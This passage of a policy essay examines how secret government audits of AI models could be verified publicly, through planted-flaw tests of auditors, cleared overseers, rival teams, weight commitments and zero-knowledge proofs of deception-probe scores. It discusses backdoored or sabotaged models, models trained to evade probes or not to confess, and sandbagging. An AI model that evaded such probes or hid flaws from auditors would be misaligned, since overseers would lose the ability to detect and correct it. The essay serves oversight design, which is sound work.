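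CAISI has published several documents since June, according to a list from NIST, its parent agency, but the model assessments among them all concern Chinese models. In July, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The assessment shows that an agency can publish a useful comparison without publishing its test questions, although officials could reply that attackers can test a downloadable model themselves.

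The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. In November the centre published draft guidance on measuring how much a model helps its users, and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's remit is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of dangerous capabilities. The remit mentions backdoors only in connection with adversaries' systems.

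The NSA's benchmark would not find a backdoor either, because it measures what a model can do to other computers and does not examine the model's internals. The programme may not have started yet. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all the models", but Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) found no confirmation that companies had begun to provide them.

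### Verdicts, methods and counts

The least an agency can publish about an interpretability audit is a verdict, such as "this model passed". Readers then have to trust the auditors' skill and honesty, and the agency's honesty in reporting what they found. Campus Technology makes a similar complaint about the cyber tests, that customers would not learn which tests the government ran, what counted as passing or how one model compared with another. A signed and dated verdict is still useful, because people can hold the signatory to it later. The yearly judgement on Huawei's equipment in Britain worked this way.

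If an agency publishes its methods and thresholds, outside experts can judge whether the audit could have worked. For example, if the agency said it had trained probes for deception at three layers and allowed no more than 20 high scores in 1,000 answers, researchers could test the same method on an open model and report how often the method failed. They would still have to trust that the agency had followed the method it published.

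*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) shows that governments have for decades published how many bits of encryption or how much computing power brought a product under export control, while keeping their methods of assessing products secret. An audit needs a slightly different division between what is public and what is secret, because a developer who knows the exact probe can train a model to evade it. The agency could publish the procedure for making probes and withhold the probes until the model is no longer in use.

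De Mooy wants yearly unclassified figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. CAISI said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, but a total alone doesn't show how many models did badly. A fuller report might list 12 interpretability audits, a typical length of nine working days and no serious faults. A reader could then compare the nine days with the 20 or more that Charnock and colleagues recommend, and conclude that the auditors had probably hurried.

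Published totals can identify a supplier when few models are audited. If an agency audited three models from known suppliers in one year and reported one failure, competitors would soon guess which model had failed. Three-year totals would hide the supplier better but delay the warning. De Mooy suggests that reviewers who fail to report at all should have to notify an inspector general or Congress.

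### Testing the auditors with planted flaws

Twelve clean audits could mean that the models were sound or that the auditors were bad at finding flaws. A planted-flaw test, which counts how many deliberately inserted flaws the auditors find, helps distinguish the two. The test can use open models, so the agency can publish the score without revealing anything about a classified model.

Suppose the auditors catch 18 of 20 flawed models. Their measured catch rate is 90%, but because the sample is small, the exact 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Auditors with a true catch rate of 68% would have a 2.5% chance of catching 18 or more. If the auditors caught 90 of 100 instead, the interval would narrow to about 82–95%.

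To apply the score to a real model, a reader also needs to assume how common flaws are and how often the auditors raise false alarms. Let *p* be the share of models with a flaw, *s* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. After a clean report, the chance that the model is flawed is

*p*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

If 5% of models are flawed and auditors wrongly flag 5% of sound models, then out of 10,000 models, 500 have a flaw, and the auditors miss 50 of them. They also clear 9,025 of the 9,500 sound models. So 50 of the 9,075 models with clean reports are flawed, or about 0.6%. At the lower end of the interval for the detection rate, this rises to 1.7%.

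| Flawed models | Flaws caught | False alarms | Chance of a flaw after a clean report | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.6% | 49% |
| 5% | 68% | 5% | 1.7% | 42% |
| 5% | 45% | 5% | 3.0% | 32% |
| 5% | 90% | 25% | 0.7% | 16% |
| 20% | 90% | 5% | 2.6% | 82% |

The 5% is an assumption, because nobody knows what share of military models have a hidden flaw. A reader who thinks 20% is more realistic can use the last row. The false-alarm rate needs testing too. If the auditors wrongly flagged one of 20 sound models, the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 25%. At 25%, a clean report would be almost as informative as before, but only about one alarm in six would be real. An agency that had wasted months on false alarms might start to ignore alarms altogether.

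The third row shows what happens if real flaws are half as easy to find as planted ones, which is quite possible. Test builders usually add a flaw late, with narrow fine-tuning, which can leave unusually clear traces in the activations. They can also plant only flaws they have thought of, and auditors probably know to look for those because they have read the same papers. A real saboteur could spend months testing a backdoor against the published tools. Auditors also keep looking during a test because they know some of the models are flawed, whereas someone who has cleared ten real models in a row may not.

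AuditBench trained its models not to confess, but a model with an accidental flaw would not have had that training. A planted-flaw score might therefore understate how well auditors would do against accidents and overstate how well they would do against sabotage. The agency should report results for accidental flaws and sabotage separately. It should also report the number of different flaws, since 20 copies of one backdoor test little more than one copy does.

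To keep screeners attentive, airport software inserts false images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage, so screeners never know when they are being tested. A separate office could likewise put a flawed copy of a model into the auditors' ordinary queue, so that they would examine it with their usual tools, deadlines and tiredness. The office would have to make sure nobody deployed the flawed copy by mistake. The public would have to trust the office to choose fair flaws and report every test, including the embarrassing ones.

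### Cleared people acting for the public

A legislator or inspector with access to the full findings can ask about things that statistics don't show, such as whether the agency fixed a fault the audit found. Members of Congress don't need security clearances, because their office entitles them to see classified material, but in practice the agencies control much of what they see. Their aides do need clearances, and few members or aides could judge whether an interpretability probe is any good. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has cleared staff and could lend them experts.

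With this kind of oversight, the public relies on a trusted person's word, and secrecy rules can prevent that person from giving it. In an open hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that the answer was wrong but could not say so. The public found out three months later from Edward Snowden's leaks.

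The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in Congress, so a member can risk disclosing secret information there. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. The Senate or House can still discipline a member who does this, and the agencies may become less willing to share information.

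The Gillibrand letter shows a better routine. According to Campus Technology, the senators asked for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. An agency that writes both versions at once must decide which facts are really secret. Congress could go further and require such reports by law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. It also lists a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would set rules for transparency and security testing. De Mooy says the bill would also require independent audits.

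Officials outside Congress can do similar work. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with cleared members, examined the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records after Snowden's leaks. In 2014 it reported publicly that it had found no terrorist threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. Few people without access could have established that. But in January 2025 President Trump removed three of the board's members, which left it without the quorum it needed for most of its work.

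Since 2015, the secret court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance has been able to appoint cleared outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases. An audit could similarly have a cleared expert whose only job is to argue that the auditors looked in the wrong places or stopped too soon. The agency would have to answer the objections in writing, and could publish how many there were and how many it accepted. Outsiders would learn more from those numbers than from another official's assurance that the audit was thorough.

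### Rival and multinational teams

Two teams give better evidence than one if each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In July 2026, two government bodies, CAISI in the US and the UK AI Security Institute, jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). It includes a chart comparing how well Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and other models turn a known software flaw into a working attack, with the margin of error.

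However, the Americans and the British had little reason to disagree about a Chinese model. An American military model that performs badly would be a harder case, because British auditors would have to contradict an ally on which their government depends for intelligence, and they might lose access to the next model. The two teams should therefore publish separate judgements on the same day, even if they conflict. Outsiders could then see from a public disagreement that something needed explaining, without learning the secret.

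Outsiders still have to trust that the governments did not agree on a story beforehand. A university group or a competing developer might be harder to silence than an ally, although a competitor has reasons to exaggerate. Even allied access is uncertain for now, because the White House has not said whether any foreign government can become a "trusted partner" under the framework, according to Axios.

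### Commitments and version changes

All of this evidence concerns the model that the auditors examined, which the agency may have changed since. To make such a change detectable, the agency can publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, called a commitment, when the audit ends. If an inspector later computes the fingerprint of the file in use and it doesn't match, the agency has changed the model.

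A plain fingerprint can reveal what is in a secret file. If the agency were using an unmodified copy of Llama, anyone could compute Llama's fingerprint and see that it matched. The agency should therefore join a long random number to the file before computing the fingerprint, and give that number only to cleared inspectors. The random number matters even more for short secrets such as "pass" or "fail", because an outsider could quickly compute the fingerprints of both words and see which one the agency had published.

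The same method can protect the full audit report. The agency commits to the report on the day the auditors sign it. When the secrecy ends 10 or 25 years later, historians can check that nobody has softened the text. The two teams in a joint audit could also commit to their separate judgements before comparing them.

For a model that changes often, the agency could keep a public list. Each entry would contain the date, the fingerprint of the new version and the fingerprint of the previous entry, so removing or rewriting an old entry would break the chain of fingerprints. The list would also need fingerprints for the standing instructions, filters and add-ons. Web browsers already rely on similar public logs to catch false security certificates.

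An ordinary citizen could then see that the last full audit was in March and that the model had changed nine times since, without learning what the changes were. If the dates were sensitive, as they might be during a war, the agency could publish them a few months late. The agency could still run a model that is not on the list. Attestation can rule this out for people who trust the chip maker, and surprise visits by cleared inspectors can reduce the risk for everyone else.

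### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs, the idea behind the preloaded neutron detectors, can also show that a computation on secret numbers was done correctly. The agency would commit to the weights, run an agreed probe on agreed prompts inside the secure facility, and publish the score with a proof file. Anyone could then use the file on an ordinary computer to check that the committed weights produced that score, without having to trust a chip maker as they would with a hardware enclave.

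It works because checking an answer can be much easier than computing it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices. Suppose the agency claims that *WX* = *Y*, where the rows of *W* are (2, 1) and (0, 3), the rows of *X* are (1, 4) and (2, 5), and the rows of *Y* are (4, 13) and (6, 15). The checker picks a random vector *r*, say (3, 1), and tests whether *W*(*Xr*) equals *Yr*, which avoids repeating the full multiplication. Here *Xr* is (7, 11), and *W*(*Xr*) and *Yr* both equal (25, 33). If the agency had changed the 13 to a 14, *Yr* would be (26, 33) and the check would fail.

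If the checker draws each number in *r* at random from more than a billion possibilities, the chance that a false answer passes is below one in a billion. Multiplying two matrices with 8,192 rows and columns takes about 550 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while the check takes about 200 million. Proof systems apply tests of this kind to committed numbers, so the checker never sees *W*. They use other techniques for the steps that are not matrix multiplications.

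The agency has to do far more work than the checker, and for years this limited the method to tiny models. In 2024, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues demonstrated ZKAUDIT, a system designed for audits, on simple recommendation systems and image classifiers. The developer commits to the data and the weights, proves that training on the data produced those weights, and then proves the answer to each audit question. zkLLM, also from 2024, proved a run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes on one data-centre processor, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025, zkGPT proved a run of the much smaller GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, and zkPyTorch took about 150 seconds per token for a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights.

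By these figures, a fixed probe is practical. At zkLLM's speed, 1,000 test conversations would take 250 hours, or about $500 of rented computing at an assumed $2 an hour. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a model with 70 billion weights would need about 1,350 hours, or about a week on eight processors. The probe itself adds almost no computation, only one short multiplication for each activation vector. An open-ended search would take much longer. An auditor training a sparse autoencoder might want activations for a billion tokens. zkLLM's tests used passages of 2,048 tokens, so at that speed, proving those activations would take one processor about 14 years even for the smaller model.

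No public proof appears to have covered a model as large as the best commercial ones, and one that did would still have practical problems. Proof systems work with whole numbers, and the agency has to round the weights and activations to fit, so the model in the proof differs slightly from the one analysts use. Most systems also reveal the model's general design, such as the number and size of its layers, which a developer may regard as a trade secret.

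The third problem is getting the proof approved for release. A security reviewer can read a one-line score, but a proof looks like 200 kilobytes of random digits, enough room for about 30,000 words. The program that makes the proof uses some random numbers, and a dishonest insider could choose them to hide a secret in the proof. Drawing those numbers from a source the insider does not control would help. Reviewers would still need a rule for releasing a file they cannot read, and no government appears to have published one.

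### Whether the probe measures what it claims

A serious objection to this approach is that a zero-knowledge proof can show that the agency computed the probe's score correctly, but not that the probe detects deception. Such a proof would have certified the probes' false alarms in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game along with the correct ones. It might even do harm if people took the word "proof" to mean that the model was safe.

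The agency could answer part of this by publishing 1,000 labelled statements that it had not used to train the probe and proving that the probe classified 960 of them correctly inside the secret model. That would rule out a broken probe, but not one that had learned to recognise something else about the false statements, such as their style.

A planted flaw would make a better test. The agency's auditors could train a small add-on that makes the model deceive users about one harmless subject. They would then prove two results for the same committed weights, one with the add-on switched on and one with it off. If the probe reacted only with the add-on on, outsiders would know it could detect at least one kind of deception in this model. Nobody appears to have tried this on a large model. A real fault might leave fainter traces than the add-on, so the test would weaken the objection but not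 remove it.

The objection applies equally to a cleared auditor with full access, who also has to decide whether a probe measures what it seems to measure. But the cleared auditor can investigate a strange score by reading the conversation behind it, while an outsider with a proof has only the score.

Outsiders could check more if they chose the probes. The agency would first commit to the model, then invite researchers to submit recipes for new probes. It would build and run each probe inside the facility and return the score with a proof. The developer could not train the committed model to evade a probe invented after the commitment. The agency could still refuse an inconvenient recipe, so it should publish every refusal with the reason. It would also have to count these scores against the audit's egress limit.
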